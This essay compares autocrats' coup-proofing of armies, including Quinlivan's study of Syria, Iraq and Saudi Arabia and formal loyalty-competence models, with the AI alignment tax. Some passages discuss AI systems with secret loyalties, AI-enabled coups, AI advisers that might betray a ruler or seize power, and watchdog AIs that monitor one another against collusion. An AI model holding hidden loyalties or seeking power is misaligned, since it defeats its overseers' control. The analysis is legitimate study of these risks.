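# Coup-proofed armies as a guide to whether autocrats would accept less capable AI in exchange for control

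## Coup-proofing, the AI safety tax and the comparison between them

Political scientists use the term coup-proofing for the measures a regime takes to stop its own armed forces from overthrowing it, such as promoting officers for loyalty, building up rival forces and spying on commanders. These measures tend to weaken an army, but many autocrats have adopted them anyway. AI researchers have a loosely similar idea called the safety tax, which is the capability, money or time that someone gives up to make an AI system safe or controllable. Little published work directly addresses whether rulers who accepted weaker armies to keep them loyal would also accept weaker AI to be sure of controlling it.

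Syria's use of Soviet tanks illustrates the military side of the trade-off between capability and control. Shortly before the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, the Soviet Union supplied Egypt and Syria with several hundred new T-62 tanks each. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) compares how the two countries used them. Egypt gave its T-62s to the brigades that crossed the Suez Canal and led the offensive. Syria gave them to the Republican Guards and two divisions behind the front, so the infantry divisions that opened the attack had none. There was a sound military reason for this, since the Syrian command wanted a strong reserve to push through any breach. But the plan for one campaign is a weaker explanation for what happened when the newer T-72 arrived years later, because it also went first to units around Damascus, while front-line units got handed-down T-62s.

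The same ruler might have to choose between two AI systems to run his air defences. One wins more simulated battles, but his engineers can't promise that it will stand down when ordered. The other loses more often but waits for a human officer to approve each launch. The history of armies suggests that he might pick the weaker system. But that history could be misleading, because the danger from a tank near the palace always came from its crew, and we don't know whether rulers see AI as more like the tank or more like the crew.

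### Coups and the measures against them

A coup is the seizure of state power by a small group within the state, usually with military backing. Hafez al-Asad took power in Syria this way in 1970, without bloodshed. Coup-makers differ from rebels in a civil war because they already hold positions inside the state. Quinlivan also distinguishes a coup from an assassination, since the plotters want to take over the government as well as remove the ruler.

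Quinlivan defines coup-proofing broadly, as any action a regime takes to prevent a military coup. In one of his smaller examples, the Saudi air force commonly restricted fuel for training flights. This limited how far the aircraft could fly and presumably how much the pilots learned.

Sudduth (2016), in *Coup-proofing and civil war*, defines coup-proofing more narrowly, as measures that reduce an army's ability to organise a coup. She excludes pay and privileges, which reduce its wish to do so. This distinction matters for any comparison with AI because a ruler has to choose between safety from coups and military strength only when he reduces the army's ability to organise one. Buying off officers costs money but leaves the army as strong as it was, or stronger, and Sudduth reports a consensus that better-funded militaries are also better able to carry out a coup. The underlying problem is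 that a force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him, which political scientists call the guardianship dilemma.

Counterbalancing means dividing the armed forces into rival organisations so that none of them can seize power alone. In the 1970s, for example, Saudi planners stationed the regular army in purpose-built cities near the borders. They placed garrisons of the National Guard, which recruits from tribes with old ties to the royal family, between the army and the capital.

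Rulers usually coup-proof with a parallel military, an armed force kept outside the regular army to protect the regime. Iraq's Republican Guard was little more than a brigade when Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, and it stayed out of the initial invasion. When the regime later sent it to fight for the city of Khorramshahr, one unit went back to the capital to guard the government. By Quinlivan's test, such a force must be able to engage, and perhaps defeat, disloyal troops close to the places that matter, but it doesn't have to be able to win a civil war.

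### How autocracies fall

Rulers have had good reason to worry about their own officers. Mattingly (2022), in *How the Party Commands the Gun*, a study of Chinese military appointments, cites figures from the political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz on how autocratic regimes broke down between 1946 and 2010. Coups accounted for 35 percent of the breakdowns, mass revolt (protest or insurgency) for 25 percent, and foreign-imposed regime change for less than 5 percent. The rest ended in other ways, including elections and changes to the rules. Mattingly also cites figures from the political scientist Erica De Bruin showing that the military led or supported about 90 percent of successful coups since 1949.

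On these numbers, a ruler who weakens his army to keep it loyal looks fairly sensible, but the numbers may understate the danger from foreign enemies. Foreign enemies can also bring a ruler down indirectly, and Mattingly cites earlier research in which autocrats who lost wars were significantly more likely to lose office. The low figure for foreign removal also reflects the strength at which rulers actually kept their armies. Had they let those armies decay further, invaders might have succeeded more often, so the figure doesn't give the odds for a ruler considering whether to weaken his army further.

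Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, report that the proportion of leaders who lost power through a coup fell after the Cold War. Military regimes, which had made up 38 percent of autocracies between 1940 and 1990, had become much rarer. SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street*, published after Viktor Yanukovych's fall in Ukraine, identifies revolt, rather than coups, as the most common way for autocrats to leave power. These two pieces count leaders, while Geddes, Wright and Frantz count regimes, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Coup-proofing may partly explain why the proportion of leaders removed by coups fell. A ruler who fears revolt still needs loyal officers because, as Mattingly points out, his soldiers have to be willing to act against the crowd.

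### The safety tax and its three forms

AI researchers more often call the safety tax the "alignment tax". Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what its developers intend. The earliest use in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry is from an August 2019 talk by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He described a tension between an AI that is "robustly trying to do what I want" and one that is competent, and called the gap between them the alignment tax. He credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk.

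Yudkowsky had framed the safety tax as added time. His page *aligning adds time* proposes that, given the same ideas and computing power, a careful project would need at least 50 percent longer than one cutting every corner, or two years longer, whichever is less. He supports this mostly by analogy with space probes, secure operating systems and hospital equipment. The estimate is an experienced guess about engineering projects in general, and he presents it as a working premise.

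The standard breakdown comes from the alignment researcher Jan Leike, who wrote *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* while working at OpenAI:

- A performance tax is a loss of ability. If the unaligned model scores Z on some task and the aligned model scores Z′, with Z′ lower than Z, the difference is the tax. Leike prefers to express it as the extra computing needed, when the model is in use, to climb back from Z′ to Z. A developer who always has to generate two answers and keep the better one to make up the loss is paying a tax of 100 percent.
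- A development tax is the added effort and expense of building the system: researchers' time, computing and payment for the people who rate the model's answers.
- A time-to-deployment tax is delay, the time between having a raw model and having one that is aligned well enough to release. For GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, Leike puts it at about nine months.

Kokotajlo (2020) had already made a similar division into performance, cost and date in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, when considering whether safe systems could compete with unsafe ones.

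The size of the tax has to be measured, and it may vary a great deal between methods. The LessWrong forum's reference page *Alignment Tax* describes the two extremes. With no tax, nobody has any reason to deploy an unaligned system. With a maximum tax, aligning the system makes it useless, so the choice is between unaligned AI and none. Leike notes that the performance tax can even be negative, since alignment training has sometimes raised scores.

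All three forms of the safety tax have rough military counterparts, although this comparison is an inference that these writers do not make themselves. Saudi pilots who flew less in training performed worse. The expense of maintaining a second army corresponds to a development cost. Syrian front-line divisions had to wait for tanks because these went to Damascus first.

Leike has companies in mind, however. He thinks that in a competitive market even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive, because customers would switch to competitors. A ruler's subjects can't easily switch to another government. The pressure on him to keep the tax low comes from rival states instead, and it may be much weaker or much stronger than a market's.

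### Three things a ruler may want from AI

"Control" is a slippery word in this discussion, and much confusion follows from letting it cover three different wishes.

Content control means making an AI system avoid forbidden subjects and repeat approved positions, as China's rules require. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, describes China's requirements for generative AI services, which include content governance and human review of politically sensitive functions. A major update can trigger a security review.

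A ruler who wants personal obedience wants a system that serves him ahead of his ministers, his generals or the law. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, warns that leaders of institutions could make an AI workforce "singularly loyal" to them. Today even dictators depend on other people to stay in power, and such a workforce would reduce that dependence. The report also warns of secret loyalties that are hard to detect. These are a risk to the ruler, because a system that appears to serve him may really serve the firm that built it or the general who ordered it.

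Controllability is the degree to which the people in charge of an AI system, whoever they are, can direct, correct and stop it. A highly controllable system would help an ambitious general stage a coup more than an erratic system would, so a ruler could reasonably want the systems he doesn't run himself to be less controllable.

An army officer can repeat the party's slogans without being loyal to the ruler, or be loyal but bad at following orders. AI systems could differ in the same ways. This makes the evidence hard to compare, because each source mainly covers a different kind of control. Research on coup-proofing is mainly about loyalty to a ruler or regime, research on the safety tax is mainly about whether developers can direct and correct their systems, and published regulations most readily document control over content. A government that spends heavily on censoring chatbots might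 still be careless about whether it could shut down an autonomous weapon.

### The comparison as five claims

AI safety researchers have already borrowed the term coup-proofing. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers might justify calling an advanced AI system safe, uses it for a form of counterbalancing in which AI systems keep one another in check. In one version, "watchdog" systems are rewarded for demonstrating that other systems attempted something unacceptable and penalized for invalid reports. The paper discusses how a developer could stop AI systems from colluding, but not what a head of state would sacrifice to get that assurance.

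The argument from coup-proofed armies to a prediction about rulers and AI depends on five claims. They need different kinds of evidence, and any one could be false even if the others are true.

1. *Rulers knowingly pay capability for loyalty.* The word "knowingly" matters, because an army can be weak through poverty or bad luck. The issue is the loyalty-competence trade-off, a ruler's choice between agents who are less likely to betray him and agents who are better at the job. Formal models work out when a calculating ruler would choose loyalty. Case studies can establish whether real ones understood the cost. War statistics bear on whether there was a cost at all, measured in battlefield effectiveness, the fighting power an army gets out of the resources it has.

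2. *The price they pay follows the balance of domestic and foreign threats.* Here the best material is records of whom rulers promoted and purged, and when. Mattingly's covers more than 10,000 appointments in China's army. Comparisons of armies under different threats help too. If rulers favoured loyalists at the same rate whatever was happening at home and abroad, the claim would be wrong.

3. *Controlling AI costs capability.* This has nothing to do with autocrats, and engineers can test it by running the same system with and without a given safeguard. If the tax turned out to be zero for the kind of control a ruler wants, he could have the strongest system and the most obedient one together, and there would be no trade-off left to study.

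4. *Rulers see AI as a danger to their rule, as they see officers.* Existing arguments pull in opposite directions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that human security forces restrain a government because they can overthrow it or refuse its orders, and that automation would weaken both restraints. On that account AI might look to a ruler like a way of escaping his officers. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure, in part because a machine can only simulate loyalty. Both are arguments about what AI would do to regimes. What rulers believe about it is a separate matter, and the evidence there has to come from laws, official statements and, most tellingly, from any capability that governments have given up.

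5. *Rivalry over AI does not outweigh that fear.* Models of technology races bear on this, as does the behaviour of governments that are trying to catch up with a competitor. Armies are a poor guide on this point. A twentieth-century autocrat could look at the record and conclude that foreigners seldom removed regimes like his, but that record has no case of a state whose rival had far more capable AI.

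## Formal models of rulers choosing between loyal and competent agents

Political economists have built formal models to work out when a ruler would do better with a loyal agent than with a competent one. Each model is a small imaginary game with a few players, the choices open to each and a rule for who gets what, and the economist works out what calculating players would do. Such a model can show that preferring mediocre officers makes sense under certain assumptions, but not that any real ruler reasoned that way. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), an economist who helped build one of the best-known models called it a "toy model", comparable to the models of the atom used in school physics courses. Toy models give a rough idea but are often impractical for precise estimates and forecasts.

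Much of this work addresses the guardianship dilemma, which is that a ruler's protectors can also remove him. According to Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, earlier theories held that rulers put coup-proofing first unless they expect a strong threat from outsiders, in which case they put military competence first. Newer models give several reasons to doubt this view, which would imply that a ruler with a dangerous rival would get the most capable AI system he could.

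### Why the better adviser is the more dangerous one

*Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, presented the first model of the choice between loyalty and competence in an autocracy, according to the political scientist Scott Gehlbach. A ruler has a vizier, or chief adviser, and faces an enemy who may or may not be strong enough to overthrow him. The vizier knows more than the ruler about the enemy's strength and can betray him. An able vizier knows when betrayal would benefit him because he can tell which plots will succeed. A less able vizier mostly stays loyal, since he could easily misjudge a plot and backing a failed one would ruin him. In this model, the rulers who hire mediocre viziers are the weak and vulnerable ones.

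*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) gives a more general version of the same interaction. In any period the ruler is vulnerable with probability q, but he doesn't know whether he is vulnerable now. He can take a precaution, which reduces his payoff by C but guarantees that he stays in power. Or he can carry on as usual and avoid that reduction, but he then loses power if he is vulnerable and someone challenges him. He hires an adviser to help him decide. The adviser's competence, θ (theta), is the probability that he reads the situation correctly, and it ranges from one half, which is no better than a coin toss, to 1.

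If the ruler survives, an honest adviser gets a wage w and a dishonest one suffers a punishment π. If the opponent takes over, the adviser gets a reward R. The ruler can't observe R, which varies because some advisers have closer ties to the opposition than others. Egorov and Sonin make R independent of competence, so they don't assume that clever people are disloyal by temperament.

An adviser who thinks the ruler is safe gains nothing by lying. The temptation comes when he sees danger, because he can report that all is well and let the ruler walk into it. He does this only if R is greater than

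w + (w + π) × (1 − q)(1 − θ) / (qθ)

The fraction at the end is the odds that the adviser is mistaken and the ruler is safe. As θ rises, the fraction shrinks, and a smaller reward is enough to make the adviser betray the ruler. If the adviser is never wrong, the fraction is zero, and he will betray the ruler for any reward above his wage.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the ruler is vulnerable a quarter of the time, the wage is 1 and the punishment is 3. When a mediocre adviser, right 60 percent of the time, sees signs that the ruler is vulnerable, the chance that the ruler really is vulnerable is only one in three, because most periods are safe and the adviser is often wrong. He will lie only if the reward is above 9. An adviser who is right 90 percent of the time can be 75 percent sure when he sees such signs, and he will lie if the reward is above about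 2.3.

Now suppose that 95 percent of potential advisers would get less than 9 from the opposition, but only 30 percent would get less than 2.3. When the ruler is in danger, the mediocre adviser notices and reports it 57 percent of the time (0.60 × 0.95), compared with 27 percent for the able one (0.90 × 0.30). But the mediocre adviser also raises more false alarms, which lead the ruler to take expensive precautions in 38 percent of safe periods, compared with 3 percent under the able adviser.

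Egorov and Sonin prove that a ruler picks a less competent adviser as the gap widens between the value of winning a power struggle and the value of losing it. With the numbers above and only these two candidates, a ruler would choose the able adviser if losing power were 4.2 times as bad as taking the precaution, and the mediocre one if it were 5 times as bad. Beyond about 5.3 times, he would ignore both advisers and take the precaution every time. The rulers who choose incompetence are therefore those who fear losing power, above all those who expect to be executed if they do.

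A ruler can reduce the trade-off between loyalty and competence by hiring more than one adviser. In Egorov and Sonin's model with two advisers, each needs a larger reward to lie, because he can't be sure the other has seen the same danger and will lie too. The ruler can then hire more competent advisers, although he still chooses less competent ones when the stakes are higher. The reasoning resembles the proposal in *Safety Cases* to have AI systems monitor one another.

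Competence in this model means judgement, so a general who commands tanks well but judges politics badly isn't dangerous in this way. Other models reach a similar trade-off from different assumptions. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov 2016) lets the subordinate choose how loyal to be, and the ruler's survival depends on that choice. The subordinate's loyalty depends on how well he could do without this ruler, and a capable man usually has better prospects elsewhere. In a paper still in progress, Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja let the right-hand man try to take the ruler's place himself, through a palace or military coup, whereas Egorov and Sonin's adviser only helps somebody else to take it.

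That last difference would matter for AI, although this is an inference, since none of these models deals with AI. An AI adviser would fit Egorov and Sonin's model if it might secretly serve someone other than the ruler, and Gehlbach's if it might try to take power for itself. If a ruler were confident that it would do neither, he would have no reason to settle for a less capable one.

### How repression leads to bad advice

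Egorov and Sonin's 2026 paper puts the adviser problem inside a longer game, in which the winner of each power struggle also decides whether to execute the loser. An execution makes the winner safer for a while, because the next challenger may take some time to appear. But it also gives him a reputation for repression. Whoever overthrows him later has good reason to kill him, since a former ruler with that reputation would probably kill his successor if he regained power. Because he has more to lose if he is overthrown, he hires less competent advisers and makes worse decisions. Egorov and Sonin call this condition "degenerate autocracy".

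The model always has an equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that nobody can gain by abandoning alone) in which every winner executes the loser, because a ruler who expects to die whatever he does has no reason to spare a rival. Under some conditions it also has one in which rulers can risk having able subordinates, and losers live and sometimes return to office. In nineteenth-century Mexico, for example, 17 of the 54 leaders held office more than once. Outside the equilibrium in which losers live, rulers who repress more effectively have worse advisers.

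Egorov and Sonin's main example is Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. They describe Vladimir Putin relying more and more on old personal connections, giving high government posts to as many as seven former bodyguards, and ignoring military and foreign-affairs experts unless they fully supported the war. They describe as anecdotal the evidence that bad intelligence and decision-making at the top led to the invasion, and a single case chosen to illustrate a theory can't test that theory.

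The case also fits the mechanism only partly. In the formal game, the ruler falls because his adviser lies about a threat or fails to notice one. Egorov and Sonin themselves say that nobody betrayed Putin over Ukraine. His inner circle failed to warn him that the war would probably be a disaster. In their theory, this is a side effect of the fear of treason, because a ruler who therefore picks people for loyalty also gets poor advice on everything else. That seems plausible, but they model the treason formally and argue for the side effect only informally.

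A rival explanation, which Egorov and Sonin regard as complementary to theirs, is that long-serving rulers tend to free themselves from the institutions that could check them, so bad decisions go through more easily. This could produce the same late-career blunders even if the advisers were as competent as before. In Spain, Francisco Franco brought in competent economic reformers in 1957–59, about two decades into his rule, which might seem to contradict both explanations. Egorov and Sonin reply that repression had fallen drastically by then, and their model predicts better appointments under those conditions.

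If they are right, a ruler's willingness to sacrifice competence for loyalty should grow with the repression he would have to answer for, rather than being fixed by his character or type of regime. If the same holds for AI, the most repressive governments would be the most likely to accept a weaker system in return for control, provided they thought AI could betray them.

### Outside threats and the loyalty of armies

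McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue that a ruler who arms against a serious enemy need not run a greater risk of a coup. In their model, a ruler decides how strong to make the army, and the army decides whether to stay loyal. The key assumption is that a coup doesn't remove the enemy, so officers who seize power must then defeat it themselves. The stronger the enemy is, the less a coup is worth to them, so a grave threat can make the army more loyal.

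Here is a much simplified version, again with invented numbers. Suppose a coup would succeed half the time, power is worth 10 to the plotters if the state then survives, and staying loyal is worth 3. If the new government would beat the enemy nine times in ten, the coup is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 4.5, so the officers rebel. If the enemy would win half the time, the coup is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5, so they stay loyal.

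The argument in the simplified version depends on loyal service holding its value better than a successful coup when the enemy is stronger. Loyal officers can also lose wars, and if defeat wiped out the value of loyal service as thoroughly as that of a coup, a stronger enemy would reduce both in proportion and the officers' choice wouldn't change. Loyal service might hold its value better because a coup disrupts the country's defence, or because a salaried officer has less to lose from defeat than a new head of state.

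McMahon and Slantchev attribute coups mainly to uncertainty about the threat. In the example, a ruler who believes the enemy is formidable feels safe giving his officers 3. If the officers know the enemy is weak, a coup is worth 4.5 to them, so the ruler's mistake about the enemy leads him to overestimate their loyalty.

In their model, as Egorov and Sonin summarise it, the ruler appoints the most competent general and disciplines him by underfunding him. The army is still weaker, but because it lacks money and equipment rather than talent. An AI counterpart might be a ruler who uses the most capable system available but restricts its computing power or its access to weapons and networks.

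In Paine's model, an army can be disloyal either by staging a coup or by declining to fight when crowds or rebels try to overthrow the ruler. Paine argues that the second risk is the main reason for a dictator to fear a competent army, because such an army often survives a change of regime, since a new government will usually have a use for it. An army run by the ruler's relatives and cronies is likely to lose its position if he falls, so it has more reason to fight. Egypt's generals made a similar choice not to fight in 2011, when they declined to crush the protests against Hosni Mubarak, and they kept their position after he fell.

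A ruler's chance of surviving an uprising is the chance that the army fights multiplied by the chance that it wins if it fights. Suppose, for illustration, that a professional army would win 90 percent of the time but fight only 40 percent of the time, while an army of cronies would win 60 percent of the time and fight 90 percent of the time. The ruler survives 36 percent of uprisings with the professionals and 54 percent with the cronies. But if the rebels are revolutionaries who would shoot the professional officers along with the ruler, those officers become as willing to fight as the cronies, and the ruler survives 81 percent of uprisings with the professional army. Whether a competent army is worth having therefore depends on what the rebels would do to its officers, not only on how strong a threat the rebels pose.

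The two models differ on whether the officers can make terms with the enemy. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, officers who remove the ruler still face the threat. In Paine's, officers may do quite well under the people who replace the ruler. The first model probably fits foreign wars better and the second popular uprisings, though there are surely exceptions. For a ruler whose rival has better AI, a similar question would be whether the engineers and officers who run his own systems could expect to keep their jobs if the rival won.

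### When control improves a ruler's chances

A ruler deciding how much capability to give up for control has to consider internal and external threats together. As an illustration, let i be the chance that people or systems under his command remove him in some period, and e the chance that an external threat does. If the two risks are independent, he stays in power with probability (1 − i)(1 − e). Trading capability for control lowers i, but it raises e because it leaves him with a weaker army or AI system.

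| Situation | Internal risk | External risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild threat, no control | 35% | 5% | about 62% |
| Mild threat, with control | 10% | 15% | about 77% |
| Severe threat, no control | 35% | 30% | about 46% |
| Severe threat, with control | 10% | 55% | about 41% |

He pays for control when the threat is mild and refuses when it is severe. Writing 0 for the risks without control and 1 for the risks with it, he pays whenever

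(1 − i₁)(1 − e₁) > (1 − i₀)(1 − e₀)

In both situations, control raises the ruler's chance of surviving his own side from 65 to 90 percent, a relative improvement of 38 percent. His chance of surviving external threats can therefore fall by up to about 28 percent, also in relative terms, before he is worse off. This means he would accept a rise in external risk from 5 percent to about 31 percent, or from 30 percent to about 49 percent.

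A ruler who faces a dangerous rival can still be better off choosing control over capability. If control raised the external risk from 30 percent to only 40, he would survive 54 percent of the time with it and 46 percent without it, so he would choose control. Rivalry makes control less attractive when it increases the danger from each loss of capability. That could easily happen with AI if a small lead decided the contest, but it is a separate assumption that models of AI races have to address. The record of regime breakdowns, in which foreigners removed few autocracies, looks more like the case where control raises external risk only modestly.

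One of the condition's several weak points is that it assumes the internal and external dangers are independent. Autocrats who lose wars are more likely to lose office, so the same crisis may bring both dangers at once. McMahon and Slantchev's argument links them in the opposite direction, because a severe external threat would make the officers more loyal before the ruler gave up any competence for control. If it lowered the internal risk without control from 35 to 15 percent, he would survive the severe case about 60 percent of the time without control, even further above the 41 percent with it. Paine's argument can imply the reverse, since strong outsiders may tempt a competent army to stand aside. Even if the four risks in the severe case stay the same, the verdict depends on how the two dangers overlap. If they never struck in the same period, their probabilities would add up, and he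 would survive 35 percent of the time with or without control.

The ruler also doesn't know these probabilities. Much of what he hears about plots comes from people who might be plotting, and advisers chosen for loyalty may be bad at judging foreign enemies. In the mild case, control is worthwhile only if it brings the internal risk below about 27 percent, so a ruler who expected 10 percent and got 30 would have been better off without it. With armies, he can at least look at how other rulers fell, but there is no comparable record of AI systems turning on rulers, so his estimate of i would be close to guesswork.

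The condition also assumes that the ruler cares only about survival and that all ways of losing power are equally bad. But if staying in power is worth 100 to him, a coup is worth 0 because it would probably kill him, and an external defeat is worth 50 because he might keep a smaller country or go into comfortable exile, then the severe case is worth about 55 without control and 65 with it. He would then give up capability for control. A ruler who wanted above all to conquer his neighbours, or to leave a powerful state to his son, might refuse control even in the mild case.

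## Quinlivan's study of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria

After a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, many observers expected Saddam Hussein's own officers to overthrow him, but by 1999 few still did. Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, wanted to know how Saddam had made himself so hard to remove, and how a future coalition might defeat a regime like his. He studied Iraq alongside Syria and Saudi Arabia, where the ruling families had also kept power for decades in a region known for coups. By his count, plotters attempted 55 coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and half of them succeeded. Syria had three successful coups in 1949 alone.

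### The five measures

Quinlivan found the same five measures in all three countries. The most basic was to give the posts that matter most in a coup to people tied to the ruler by family, tribe or religion. Saddam married two of his daughters to key officials.

Quinlivan estimates how large a security force such ties can supply. The Asad family's religious minority, the Alawites, made up about 12 percent of Syria's population. If every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, there would have been 13.7 of them for every 1,000 Syrians. The United States has slightly more than two police officers per 1,000 people, but a state in an internal conflict may need as many as 20. So a small minority can police a country if nearly all its men take part, but then it has hardly anyone left for the army.

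A ruler who wants a large army therefore has to arm people he doesn't trust, and a parallel military makes this less dangerous. Quinlivan thinks the parallel military needs the same heavy weapons as the regular army, so that plotters take it seriously, and a line to the ruler that bypasses the defence ministry. On his account, coup-proofing had a military benefit as well as drawbacks, because it let rulers build bigger regular armies than they could have recruited from loyal groups alone. This affects how we should measure the effectiveness lost to coup-proofing, since probably no Syrian ruler would have allowed the strong, unified army that we might compare with Syria's. If the same holds for AI, which is an inference, reliable controls might lead a ruler to use more AI overall, even if each control made it somewhat less capable.

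Parallel forces can also turn on the ruler. Hafez al-Asad had put his brother Rifaat in charge of the Defense Companies, the largest force in Damascus. When Hafez fell ill in late 1983, he came to suspect that Rifaat wanted to replace him. Hafez brought the Special Forces and part of an armoured division into the capital to reinforce the Republican Guard, and the two sides faced each other for weeks before Rifaat backed down. Hafez then sent him abroad and cut back the Defense Companies. Saddam later added the Special Republican Guard, which protected him from the ordinary Republican Guard as well as other threats.

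The three governments also ran several security agencies that watched the army and one another. Iraq had relied on a single security chief, Nazim Kzar, until he nearly succeeded in a coup in June 1973. It then added more agencies, and one of its agencies had 5,000 people, enough to place agents in every military formation.

These measures took money, which Saudi Arabia and Iraq had from oil. Syria had less to spend, so it rewarded its supporters with valuable import licences, and its security officials profited from smuggling.

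### Why these rulers trained their officers

The remaining measure complicates the idea that rulers traded competence for loyalty. All three governments set up military academies and staff colleges, and Quinlivan argues that the technical skills that officers learned there made coups less likely.

Quinlivan reasons that a trained officer can estimate how much force he would need to defeat the units guarding the capital, and that he plans for the worst case. The officer therefore wants more units in the plot, which means approaching more people, and each approach gives the security agencies another chance to find out. He also wants detailed, coordinated plans, which take time and leave traces. An officer with less training might underestimate the danger, drive a few tanks to the palace and succeed by luck.

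This seems to contradict Egorov and Sonin's model, in which able advisers are the dangerous ones, but the two can be reconciled. In both accounts, competent people are good at judging which plots would succeed. If the ruler has made nearly every plot hopeless, a competent officer will see that and stay loyal. Parallel forces and surveillance might then let a ruler employ abler people than he otherwise could. However, Quinlivan argues from logic that competent officers will be deterred, and gives no example of officers who dropped a plot because their training led them to expect it to fail.

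Evidence from Iraq also counts against Quinlivan. In *Statement of Mr. Kevin M. Woods* (2006), Kevin Woods, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, told a committee of the US Congress that in the last decade or so of his rule, Saddam forbade rigorous training because he feared that manoeuvres would turn into a coup. Woods added that Saddam restricted even social contact between senior officers, and that most of the competent ones ended up retired or dead.

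The disagreement may come partly from the different kinds of training involved. A ruler could sensibly want staff colleges, which teach officers to weigh risks, but fear field exercises, which give them armed troops who are already on the move. But Woods describes a regime that had given up skill as well as coordination, which is hard to reconcile with Quinlivan's account.

### Where the armies lost strength

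Coup-proofing didn't necessarily produce bad units. Soldiers in the parallel forces had better weapons and higher pay, and they tended to serve longer, so they had more time to train. Quinlivan attributes the loss of military effectiveness to problems at a higher level, in getting the right units to the right place and making them fight together.

Rulers kept some of their most useful capabilities, such as special forces, inside the parallel military, so the rest of the army had to do without them unless the ruler released them. This arrangement could work if trusted commanders planned an operation carefully in advance, as Iraq's did in the offensives that ended its war with Iran, but it worked much worse when plans had to change quickly. Coordination was so poor in 1990 that, according to Iraq's chief of staff at the time, the Republican Guard invaded Kuwait without his knowledge.

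These armies also had trouble with reserves, the forces an army holds back to exploit a breakthrough or prevent a defeat. Most regular units were on the borders, so only the parallel forces were free to move, and they were also guarding the ruler. Powell (2017) similarly argues that relying on such forces is most problematic when a ruler is reluctant to send them away from the capital.

Finally, Iraq, like Syria, gave new equipment to its parallel forces first.

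Syria's decision to hold back its T-62 tanks in 1973 shows how these problems could combine. The divisions that attacked first had surprise and a carefully scripted plan, but they lacked the best tanks. By the time the T-62s joined the battle, the surprise was gone and Syria was making desperate attempts to break through. The Republican Guards fought as a single brigade, while the other Syrian forces fought as whole divisions. The Guards seem to have lost many of their T-62s on the third day, in an attack by just two battalions, and the Israelis rated their performance "very mediocre".

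The comparison with Egypt, whose T-62s led its offensive, suggests that where Syria placed its tanks mattered, but we can't tell how much. The two armies attacked over different ground and against different Israeli units, and Quinlivan doesn't estimate how Syria would have done with T-62s in its first wave. The Israelis' low opinion of the Guards is also hard to reconcile with the claim that parallel units were good. And Saudi Arabia, which coup-proofed as thoroughly as the others, routinely gave its front-line forces the best equipment it had, so a ruler could evidently protect himself without sending new weapons to the rear.

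Quinlivan warns that anyone who counts the weapons and units of a coup-proofed army will overestimate its strength. He doesn't discuss AI, but a similar mistake would be easy to make there. A ruler could buy the most capable systems available and still lose much of their value, for instance by reserving them for his security service, forbidding them to share data with the army's systems or insisting on approving their decisions himself. If we looked only at which models his government owned, we would see no sign that he had sacrificed any of that value for control.

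### Saddam's survival in 1991

The strongest evidence that Saddam got something in return comes from the weeks after his defeat in Kuwait. Kurds revolted in the north, and retreating soldiers turned on the regime around Basra in the south. The southern uprising at first spread along the main roads at slightly more than 100 kilometres a day, and it reached Karbala, just south of Baghdad, in six days.

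Baghdad itself stayed quiet. Coalition intelligence had reported at least two Republican Guard brigades in the city and a mechanised infantry division forming nearby, and coalition aircraft don't appear to have attacked any of them. The police stayed at their posts, and the government still controlled the food supply. According to Woods, the Guard had accomplished little against the coalition but put down the rebellion with devastating effect.

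Saddam also had some luck, because the coalition hadn't set out to remove him and didn't march on Baghdad. Many people in the capital owed their jobs to the regime, and rebel violence against officials' families may have pushed some waverers back to his side. The episode therefore shows that a coup-proofed regime could survive a crushing defeat by an enemy that then stopped, which is an easier test than facing one that kept going.

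### Three regimes picked because they had survived

Quinlivan calls the survival of the three regimes "the essential demonstration" that their coup-proofing worked. This is a weak argument, because he chose the regimes after they had survived. A ruler who took all five measures and fell anyway wouldn't be in the study, so we can't use it to estimate how often the measures succeed.

Factors other than coup-proofing could also explain why coups became rarer. Coups had declined by 1980 in Egypt and Algeria as well as in Iraq and Syria, and Quinlivan mentions that officers had lost prestige through military defeats and that military governments had failed to solve their countries' problems. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which uses a larger sample, concludes that the general risk of a coup stays high even for rulers who last a long time.

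Three cases are more useful for seeing how the measures work and where their drawbacks lie. The near misses, Kzar's attempt in Iraq in 1973 and Rifaat's challenge in Syria in 1984, both came from men who controlled too large a share of the forces meant to protect the ruler, as we would expect if dividing those forces matters.

The study gives less evidence about whether rulers knew how much military capability they were giving up for control. Quinlivan thinks they found their methods by trial and error and may not have foreseen what their regimes would become. He also couldn't observe how such regimes end, though those in Iraq and Syria have since fallen.

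### Iraq in 2003

American and British forces invaded Iraq in March 2003 and overthrew Saddam in less than three weeks. *Why Was the Iraqi Resistance to the Coalition Invasion So Weak?* (Hosmer, 2007) summarises a study based largely on interviews with former senior Iraqi officials. The study supports Quinlivan's account of which military abilities coup-proofing weakens. Saddam barred both the regular army and the Republican Guard from Baghdad, so they had to defend it from outside, where they were easy targets for aircraft. According to Hosmer's full study for RAND, commanders couldn't deal with neighbouring units outside their own chain of command without permission. Guard commanders needed written approval from the office of Saddam's son Qusay to move a vehicle for repair.

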